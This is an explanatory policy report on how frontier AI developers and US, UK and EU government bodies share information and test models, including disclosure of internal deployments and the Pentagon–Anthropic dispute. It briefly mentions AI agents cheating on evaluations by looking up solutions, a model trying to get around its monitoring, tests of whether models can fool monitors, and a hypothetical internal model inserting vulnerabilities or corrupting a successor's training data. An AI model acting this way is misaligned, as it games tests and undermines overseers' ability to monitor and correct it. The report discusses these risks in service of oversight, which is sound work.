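# Civilian-led coordination between frontier AI developers and national governments

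## What a coordination body is and who takes part

A coordination body is an organization whose job is to pass information and arrange joint work between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and a government, whether or not it can also give orders. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States and the European Union soon had their own. These bodies differ in size, legal powers and the part of government to which they belong, but they all respond to the fact that a few companies know far more about the most capable AI models than the governments that have to deal with the consequences. This information asymmetry also runs the other way, since governments know things about weapons and hostile states that no AI company does.

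Most of the leading Western developers are American, and the dispute over who should run the exchange is sharpest in the United States. A small civilian testing center in the Commerce Department led it until mid-2026. Since then, leadership has moved towards intelligence agencies and the White House.

### Developers, evaluations and the moment of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is one of the few companies that train such models. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that leaders from six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump when they met at the White House on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

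"Frontier" is a relative term, and a model that leads today may be ordinary in a year. Officials who write rules therefore have to define fixed categories, and these differ between jurisdictions. EU law applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as models that can perform many different tasks. This category includes many models that are not at the frontier. The American category of "covered frontier model", from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is narrower and depends on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public definition of the term.

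An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, testers write a set of tasks, run the model on them, score the answers and compare the score with those of other models or people. To test safeguards, they try to persuade the model to give help it should refuse. DualChem is a recent example of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Scale AI published it in October 2026 through a partnership with the Commerce Department's testing center. It is meant to help government agencies determine how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

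Scores of this sort are easily inflated. A model that saw the questions during training may do well without having the skill, so testers try to keep some of their material private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Models that work as agents, taking actions on a computer instead of only answering, can also cheat, for instance by looking up a published solution. Even with an accurate score, someone still has to answer the main question of how much capability is too much.

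Governments care about release because a developer can change course more easily before it than after. Before release, the developer alone controls who uses the model, and it can add safeguards, narrow the group of users or hold the model back. On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Once a model is on sale as an online service, anyone with an account may use it, although the company can still restrict or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it loses that control, because nobody can recall the copies.

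How a model is released also determines how much a government needs the company's cooperation to test it. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026, and the American testing center assessed it afterwards, according to the center's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Testers can download such a model without asking its developer. But if a model is unreleased and runs on the company's own servers, the company has to give testers access, which is called pre-deployment access. Most arrangements between developers and governments depend on it.

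Cybersecurity is a further reason for early access. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so a few weeks' head start may let defenders repair their systems first. But developers use their models internally before they sell them, and a scheme that starts at release would miss any damage a model does during that period.

### Four jobs that are often confused

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model is unusually good at helping people make a toxic chemical. Four different things might happen next, and each calls for a different kind of organization.

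The developer might tell the government about the danger, and the government might share what its own experts know. This kind of information exchange requires people whom both sides trust and a secure way to talk, but no laboratory. The Commerce Department's center is formally assigned this job, as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse under the Treasury with a similar job, which is meant to collect and check reports of software flaws and set priorities for repairing them.

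The government might also run its own evaluations instead of relying on the developer's. This is much more demanding because it takes specialist staff, computing power and access to the model. The Commerce center leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with companies. Private testers can also do part of this work. Under the September accord, the companies are to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results, none of which requires a government laboratory.

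Someone might then use the results to recommend that the developer release the model, wait, add a safeguard, or limit access to certain customers. The developer still formally makes the decision, but the advice may carry more weight when the adviser belongs to a government that is also a large customer. In May 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company with such a contract has a reason to accommodate the government even when no statute requires it.

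An arrangement becomes regulation when the company can no longer decline. The clearest example is the EU's AI Office, which since August 2, 2026 can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). By contrast, a clause in the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bars reading the order's frontier-model section as authority for a mandatory license or permit.

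One organization can do several of these jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. The EU's AI Office also both carries out evaluations and imposes penalties. But a company that expects a fine from the body reading its report will probably have lawyers write it. Companies may tell more to a body that has no enforcement powers, though that body may be less able to act on what it learns.

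### What "civilian-led" means

A coordination body is civilian-led when its head, its budget and its default rules on publication belong to an agency that is neither military nor an intelligence service. Intelligence services may still help, and in some fields they have to, because a standards agency has little knowledge of its own about foreign hackers or weapons programs. For example, the Commerce Department's center works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations and evaluation methods, which does not by itself make it a military body.

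The center's head decides which models to test first and who hears the results, while the budget determines whether it has staff to test them. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a legal basis, thinks it likely needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

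Default rules on publication are less visible, but they determine whether a finding is released when nobody intervenes. A civilian science agency normally publishes its findings unless it has a reason to withhold them. An intelligence agency normally keeps its findings classified, meaning legally marked as secret, until someone clears them for release.

Civilian ownership does not guarantee openness. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the Commerce center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, even though it was still part of the Commerce Department. Including civilian agencies also helps little if someone else makes the decision. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury and a civilian cybersecurity agency share the design work, but the director of the National Security Agency uses a secret test to decide which models the scheme covers,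 so that part of the scheme is not civilian-led.

A body run by White House staff can meet the definition of "civilian-led" because the White House is neither an armed force nor an intelligence service. The White House is much closer to the president than an agency with its own head and budget, but the definition doesn't require independence from politics.

### The participants

Eight American bodies have a part in the exchange:

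- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing center.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent within the Commerce Department and works on measurement methods and voluntary standards.
- The NSA, or National Security Agency, is a signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.
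- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and directs the cyber defense of civilian federal systems.
- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and works with CAISI on evaluations.
- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.
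- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, is the president's science office, also in the White House.
- The Treasury is the finance ministry, and Executive Order 14409 gave it the lead on the clearinghouse for software flaws.

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Since autumn 2026 its name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report calls the center CAISI in all three periods.

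Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization inside the government. According to its official page, its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its website still lists the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* as its parent, but that department existed only until 2026, when the government divided its work among three others, according to the department's archived page.

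The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and supports the national authorities that apply the rest of the law. It is the only body described here whose main task is to regulate AI developers. The Commission lists evaluations, requests for information and sanctions among the Office's powers.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

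- November 2023: Britain sets up the AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed body of its kind according to Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The United States announces its own in the same month.
- January 24, 2024: A decision of the European Commission establishes the AI Office, as OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) records.
- February 14, 2025: The British government announces the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute.
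- June 2025: The US Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access to advanced models.
- August 2, 2026: The EU AI Office gains the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.
- August 3, 2026: The White House says that its voluntary testing framework is final but does not disclose the document, as reported by Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
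- September 29, 2026: Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign the voluntary accord on "self-policing".
- October 4, 2026: Trump names the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
- November 8, 2026: The Associated Press reports that the administration has asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

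## Deciding what each side needs to know

A request for "all safety-relevant information" is not much use. A company would respond with an overwhelming number of documents or with whatever its lawyers consider the minimum, and an intelligence agency would probably not respond. A coordination body therefore has to decide who should receive each piece of information, how early and in how much detail, and assess how much harm a leak would do.

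### A list for both directions

Developers know how their models did in tests, including unpublished ones. They also know what they plan to train next, what unreleased models are doing inside the company, where their security is weak and when something nearly went wrong. Governments track hostile hackers, hold secret knowledge about weapons, and know which power grids and water systems would be easy to break into. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, lists classified intelligence, expertise in defense against cyber and weapons threats, and secure computing environments as things no private company can replicate. The point is hard to dispute, although OpenAI would benefit from access to all of these.

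For the United States, a workable list might look like this:

| Information | Who needs it | How early | How much detail | What disclosure could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test results | CAISI's testers; other agencies get a summary | Before wide use inside the company, and again before release | Scores, methods and how hard the testers tried | Attackers learn what to look for; a launch may slip |
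| Developers' training plans | The few officials who plan testing | Some months ahead | Rough size and date | Rivals learn the company's strategy |
| Developers' internal use of unreleased models | CAISI and officials who follow the pace of AI research | Within days of a major change, otherwise quarterly | Tasks, degree of autonomy, share of the work that people check | Rivals learn working methods; officials may object to them |
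| Developers' security weaknesses | Government cyber defenders | As soon as the company confirms that model weights are at risk | What an intruder could reach; the technical route only if the government helps with the repair | A leak helps thieves |
| Developers' near misses | CAISI and, without company names, other developers | Within weeks | What happened and what stopped it | Embarrassment and lawsuits |
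| Governments' knowledge of hostile operations | Developers' security staff | While the operation is still running | Methods and technical traces, without the source | The adversary changes its methods and the source dries up |
| Governments' classified weapons knowledge | Evaluators with clearance | Before anyone designs the tests | Test questions, or a verdict on the answers | The knowledge could itself help someone build a weapon |
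| Governments' knowledge of weak infrastructure | Evaluators of cyber capabilities and operators of the systems | Before a model with strong hacking skills goes into wide use | Type of system and seriousness of the flaw | Attackers get a list of targets |

The recipient often needs much less information than the holder has. Suppose a company wants to find out whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent. A government chemist with clearance can write the questions and grade the answers without explaining why a particular answer is dangerous. The company learns that the model gave real help on, say, four tasks out of fifty, and can strengthen its safeguards. But the company cannot check the grading, and it will find it harder to fix a fault that nobody is allowed to describe to it.

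Developers should share training plans with the government earliest, but in the least detail. CAISI has to find staff and computing time for a big test, so it helps to know roughly when a much larger model will be ready. But these plans are among a company's most valuable secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that details about computing power and model families could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. It suggests that developers give information about model families to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay.

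Near misses are easy to leave off such a list because nobody was harmed. If an engineer happens to notice that a model tried to get around its monitoring, the company has learned something useful to every other developer but may have no legal duty to tell anyone.

### What companies have promised and shared

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. One was to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on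 every indicator. They agreed in 76 percent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. The four indicators on information sharing produced very different results:

| Indicator | Companies that met it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
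| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the easiest indicator because they had joined a consortium run by CAISI. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through the consortium. The two companies that met the last indicator, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed agreements that let CAISI test their models directly. Selling AI systems to the government or testifying before Congress did not count.

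These figures could understate or overstate how much companies told the government. A company got a zero if the researchers found no public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so some companies may have told officials a good deal in private. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for agreements that permit access, which don't show what CAISI learned. The study measures how many companies had a visible channel to the government, and at the end of 2024 very few did.

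Another way to judge companies is to read the commitments in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they identify and handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

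One criterion covers information sharing with both governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent on it, Amazon 75, Google DeepMind 50 and OpenAI 10. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25 percent or less. Anthropic did well because it had specifically promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 Standard, a defined level of safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework was clear about the kinds of information the company would share but named only "appropriate government authorities" as recipients.

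OpenAI was one of two companies with a visible channel to the government in the first study and ranked near the bottom in the second. The results are compatible, since the first team counted a signed agreement with CAISI and the second read the text of the company's framework. A company that shares a lot without having promised to can stop without breaking a commitment. Written commitments can also be weakened, as Stelling and colleagues found with xAI. Its February 2025 framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify".

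For the newest scores, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−. These grades are a poor guide to cooperation with governments because they also cover matters such as lobbying and whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models.

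The institute's survey of companies is more useful here. The institute asked each company whether it has a written policy of notifying an outside authority when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the model will never be released. OpenAI said it has no such policy. Google DeepMind pointed to its framework, under which it "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities.

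An earlier edition of the index (Future of Life Institute, 2025) recorded Anthropic's pledge to notify the US government about models that need stronger protection. Anthropic's July 2026 entry instead describes procedures for reporting incidents under Californian and EU law. Those procedures start when something has gone wrong, whereas the pledge applied as soon as a model needed stronger protection. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic has stopped notifying officials about capable models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a durable alternative.

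Companies also share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities under an agreement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had successfully shared such information. The Future of Life Institute notes that the forum did not disclose which companies took part or what kinds of incidents they discussed.

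### Why companies withhold bad news and agencies fail to use it

If a company reports a failure of its own monitoring, a regulator, a court or a journalist may later read the report. The report may also reveal working methods to rivals or weak defenses to attackers. Charnock and colleagues discuss most of these worries and think companies can manage them by publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. They concede that confidentiality does not help when the company's main fear is that the regulator will dislike the report.

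A company that has to disclose whatever it finds out about its own practices may decide not to look very hard. This is worse than ordinary secrecy, because then not even the company's own managers have the information.

Charnock and colleagues consider developers' temptation to mislead weak, since written reports leave a record that regulators can use if a claim later turns out to be false. That seems right for outright lies but is less convincing for omissions, because an outsider who cannot see the models has little chance of noticing what is missing, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such reports are hard to verify.

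*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper from the policy group ARI, proposes that the government punish knowingly false statements but never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. Companies that corrected their own errors in good faith would also be protected. This would remove one reason for silence, but a truthful filing could still lead to stricter reporting duties or count against the company when examiners judge whether it has followed its own framework. Some of that is unavoidable, because the government would have little reason to collect information it could never act on.

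The most common danger on the government's side is probably that it receives a report and does nothing. CAISI's budget is small, and a single frontier developer could keep much of its staff busy. ARI expects that a federal examiner could maintain the necessary expertise but doubts that it could continuously examine every developer in every field of risk. OpenAI wants a legal deadline for CAISI's pre-release tests, after which a company could release its model without penalty even if CAISI had not finished. That would protect companies from delays at CAISI, but it would also let them release models that CAISI lacked the staff to finish testing.

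Even with more money, the office that receives a report may not employ the person who understands it. For example, a finding about viruses might go to software testers at CAISI while the relevant biologists work for another department. OpenAI therefore proposes that national security and scientific agencies make staff and data available to CAISI immediately. Figures can also be useless when each company calculates them differently. ARI would base its proposed filings on numbers that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, and treat companies' own estimates as a supplement.

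An agency may also understand a report but not know who is supposed to act on it. Whoever drafts the list can guard against this by writing next to each item which decision it is meant to inform. If nobody can name one, the item should probably be removed, because each unnecessary report makes it easier to overlook an important one.

### Disclosure about models used inside the company

Internal use is where governments depend most on what companies choose to reveal. Anyone can try a released model, but only the developer's staff see how the company uses an unreleased one. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged" work within a company, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining important infrastructure. Their definition includes models that the public can also use, because they are concerned with the job the model does.

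They sort the information that developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, where they are clearly stronger, and how they score on a few tests of research and programming skill. Of the computing power it uses to run models internally, it would also report the share that goes to these models, so that outsiders could spot a sudden jump. News of a large shift towards internal use might push rivals to speed up their own research, so where a summary is not enough, the figures would be kept confidential. The tests are also demanding to run, and the best models may soon score too high for the results to mean much.

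Usage covers the tasks the models perform, how long they work without a person steering them (which may be seconds or days), and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. These details indicate roughly how much damage an error could do before someone noticed. Because they might also expose a company's methods, Charnock and colleagues would make only a general description public.

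Safety mitigations include monitoring, activity logs and tests of whether a model can fool its monitors. Precise details of these defenses are the most security-sensitive information, because they would help an intruder and perhaps a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. But outside scrutiny can improve the defenses. David Rein of METR, an independent evaluation organization, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

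Governance covers who may use the models, which uses the company forbids, how staff can raise concerns, and how often managers revise the rules. Most of this information is less sensitive, though it may be embarrassing. Companies might also point to a competitor with weaker rules as an excuse for not improving their own.

For a developer that cannot answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions, one from each category:

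- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- Which worrying behaviors does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?

They want a company to report whenever its internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a separate report to an extra chapter in the document that accompanies a new model, because such a chapter would probably leave out work unconnected with the release. To keep the burden down, they favor requiring a full account after a large jump in risk and, after a quiet quarter, little more than confirmation that the last report still holds.

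### A research model that the company never releases

Suppose a company finishes a model in January that is unusually good at AI research. The company decides not to sell it, because it is expensive to run and gives the company an advantage over its rivals. From February most of the research staff use the model, and by June it has written much of the code for training its successor. The company gives CAISI access to the successor in October and plans to start selling it in November.

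If release is the trigger, CAISI hears nothing for eight months after the January model goes into wide use, and then it tests a different model. Its tests might show that the successor refuses dangerous requests, but probably not whether the January model had inserted a vulnerability into the company's code or corrupted the successor's training data, two of the dangers that Charnock and colleagues describe. They also wouldn't help if a foreign intelligence service had stolen the January model in April. And if the company also kept the successor for itself, CAISI would not be called in at all.

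Executive Order 14409 adds another filter, because it selects models by their cyber capabilities. A model that programs well enough to speed up AI research might well pass that test, but the test would not measure how much the model can speed up research, which matters most in this case.

Parts of the example have already happened. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development, and staff reported that it made them four times as productive on average. This does not necessarily make new models arrive four times as fast, because research also has to wait for computing time. Anthropic voluntarily published test results for Mythos before releasing it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had completed their safety tests only after the company had put its model into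 broad internal use.

With regular reports, the start of wide use in February would count as a significant change, and even a company that disagreed would have to report within 90 days. ARI proposes a tighter schedule, modeled on listed companies' filings to the US financial regulator. Developers would report every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. CAISI might learn in the spring that experts now review 30 percent of the changes to the training process, down from 90 percent. It could then ask why, or suggest that an outside team test the monitoring.

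The government could also warn the company about threats in return. A model that speeds up AI research is an obvious target for theft, and the NSA may know that a foreign intelligence service is trying to get into the company's network. But if nobody in the government knows that the model exists, nobody will realize how urgent it is to warn the company.

OpenAI accepts that tests tied to release may not give governments enough information. It proposes that developers share measurements of AI-driven AI research with CAISI and that qualified outside assessors check them periodically. California already requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but its law does not specify what developers must reveal about the models themselves.

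Even a good schedule leaves two difficulties. First, somebody has to define a "significant change", and a company whose staff hand over a little more work to the model each week may never notice one. The 90-day limit helps only if each report repeats the same measurements, so that slow drift becomes visible. Second, somebody has to check what the company writes. In 2026 METR published a report on the risks of internal use, for which four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave it access to their strongest internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first such assessment to cover several companies. It suggests that outsiders can examine such models before release, at least when the developers agree.

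## Choosing who leads: a civilian agency, an intelligence or defense agency, or the White House

Developers voluntarily gave METR access to their internal models. Whether they would do the same for a government probably depends on which part of it asks. A company that would show a weak safeguard to a government scientist might hesitate to show it to an intelligence agency, or to a department it is negotiating a contract with. Who leads also affects what classified information testers receive and whether other departments cooperate. No American agency does well in all of these areas.

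### What a civilian agency offers

Most people who understand frontier models work at companies and universities, and many of them are foreign citizens who could not easily get a security clearance. A civilian agency can consult them and let them publish. CAISI has already attracted some of them. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls CAISI the government's densest concentration of AI talent and recommends that Congress make it the bridge between industry and government.

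Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. If a testing center explains how it measured a model's knowledge of chemistry, a university group can repeat the test on an open model and object to the scoring. But the center has to be free to publish. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its model assessments in June 2026.

It is less clear that companies trust civilian agencies more. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. The AI Office is entirely civilian, so the power to punish seems to deter companies whether or not the agency holding it is civilian.

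Foreign governments can work with a standards institute under a public agreement, whereas cooperation with an intelligence agency usually goes through secret channels. But a civilian department can quickly lose those governments' confidence. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company suspended access for everyone.

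A civilian center can also have a mandate beyond hacking, which is the NSA's specialty and the basis for selecting models under Executive Order 14409. It can bring in biologists for one problem and machine-learning researchers for another.

A measurement institute is also separate from the agencies that want to use the models. An army wants few restrictions on what it buys, and a spy agency may see a dangerous hacking model as a useful tool. The institute has neither motive, although its parent department may have other interests. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

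The main weakness of the American center, CAISI, is its small staff, which the America First Policy Institute puts at only 20 to 30 full-time employees. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is a rough measure, because companies decide what goes into these documents. But UK AISI is also a civilian body and has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI is limited more by a lack of resources and political support than by its civilian status.

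### What intelligence and defense agencies offer

Intelligence and defense agencies already have the classified information about hackers and weapons that realistic tests require. They also have many employees with security clearances, while a civilian center may have to wait months before a new recruit can read the relevant files.

Secure computing is a limited reason to put a defense or intelligence agency in charge, because these agencies appear to be short of it. The America First Policy Institute says the shortage of computing power for classified work is most acute in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In 2025 the military command responsible for the Middle East acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the department had that much capacity on classified networks. Commercial data centers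 had tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. With 28, testers can run a large model, but not the thousands of long trials that a thorough test of an AI agent may require. The NSA may have much more computing power than it discloses.

Defense agencies can often buy and hire faster than civilian agencies. Congress lets the Pentagon buy technology under flexible agreements that many civilian agencies cannot use, and hire a limited number of experts outside the normal federal rules. The hiring exemption helps because the ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000, by the institute's figures. But faster buying and hiring doesn't guarantee good contact with developers. The institute gives the example of Chinese companies that copy American models' abilities by training on their outputs. The intelligence agencies have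 the authority to watch and disrupt these companies, but no clear motivation to do so and little regular contact with the American developers affected.

The NSA also has an interest in the result. It spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones. When it learns of a software flaw, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for its own operations. The government has a procedure for weighing these choices, but the NSA provides the secretariat under the charter published in 2017. A model that finds many flaws makes the conflict more serious. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency hopes to see every model while it plays a key role in the government's testing program.

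The NSA's director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers and sets the standard they have to meet. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) criticizes this in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* because nobody outside validates the decision. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that large developers may be content with a secret and discretionary process, since they have access to the officials who run it and their smaller competitors do not. Putting an intelligence agency in charge therefore does not necessarily make the government tougher on the companies.

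### What the White House offers

The best reason to put White House staff in charge is that they can speak for the president, who can give the Treasury orders that neither the Commerce Department nor the NSA can give. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes how badly this worked in the spring of 2026. Congress had created the post of National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate policy across departments. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for action on AI, reportedly because he thought the director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. Their colleagues prepared an executive order, but President Trump withdrew it hours before it was due to be signed, reportedly at the urging of David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew beforehand.

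Cairncross's office had 85 employees and no authority over other departments' cyber spending. Two earlier commentators whom Frazier quotes predicted that its influence would depend on the director's closeness to the president. Frazier would strengthen the post by modeling it on the US Trade Representative, to whom Congress gave "primary responsibility" for trade policy. A clear mandate would help when two secretaries disagree about who is in charge, but much less if the president preferred to listen to someone else.

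Central authority doesn't ensure that anyone uses the test results, either. Before the June order against Anthropic, CAISI seems to have tested the model, and CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people the president listened to, in which the evaluations seem to have had little effect.

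White House officials can also lose their jobs suddenly. Cairncross left in November 2026, and *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, would take over as acting director. Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run the office while Davies sought Senate confirmation. Clayton was already Director of National Intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, so White House leadership and intelligence leadership largely overlap for now.

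Supporters of a closer tie between CAISI and the White House told the Associated Press that it might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, as ABC News reported. Critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the industry. Both could happen. Comparing models over several years also requires staff who stay when the president leaves, and the White House is poorly suited to provide them.

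### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department buys AI models, tests them before use, and can exclude a supplier as a danger to national security. Its 2026 dispute with Anthropic involved all three roles. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief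 executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its models without restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The National Nuclear Security Administration was among the agencies that obeyed, and it issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. That agency looks after the country's nuclear weapons and employs the kind of specialist a coordination body needs.

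The Pentagon had a serious argument that armed forces cannot rely on a supplier that might interfere with its product during a war, because they cannot inspect a model to make sure it hasn't been altered. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of hidden "biases or backdoors". He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, had questioned the use of its technology during a military operation, and was being hostile in the press.

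But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Before the department uses any new Claude model, it and its cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. Michael did not explain in his memorandum why these tests would miss a hidden fault. So the department had a way to investigate its fear but, as far as the evidence in the case shows, did not use it before acting. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

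The courts have disagreed about whether the government's designations of Anthropic were lawful. On August 27, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and gone beyond what the statute allows. She also noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing, one of the two judges in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

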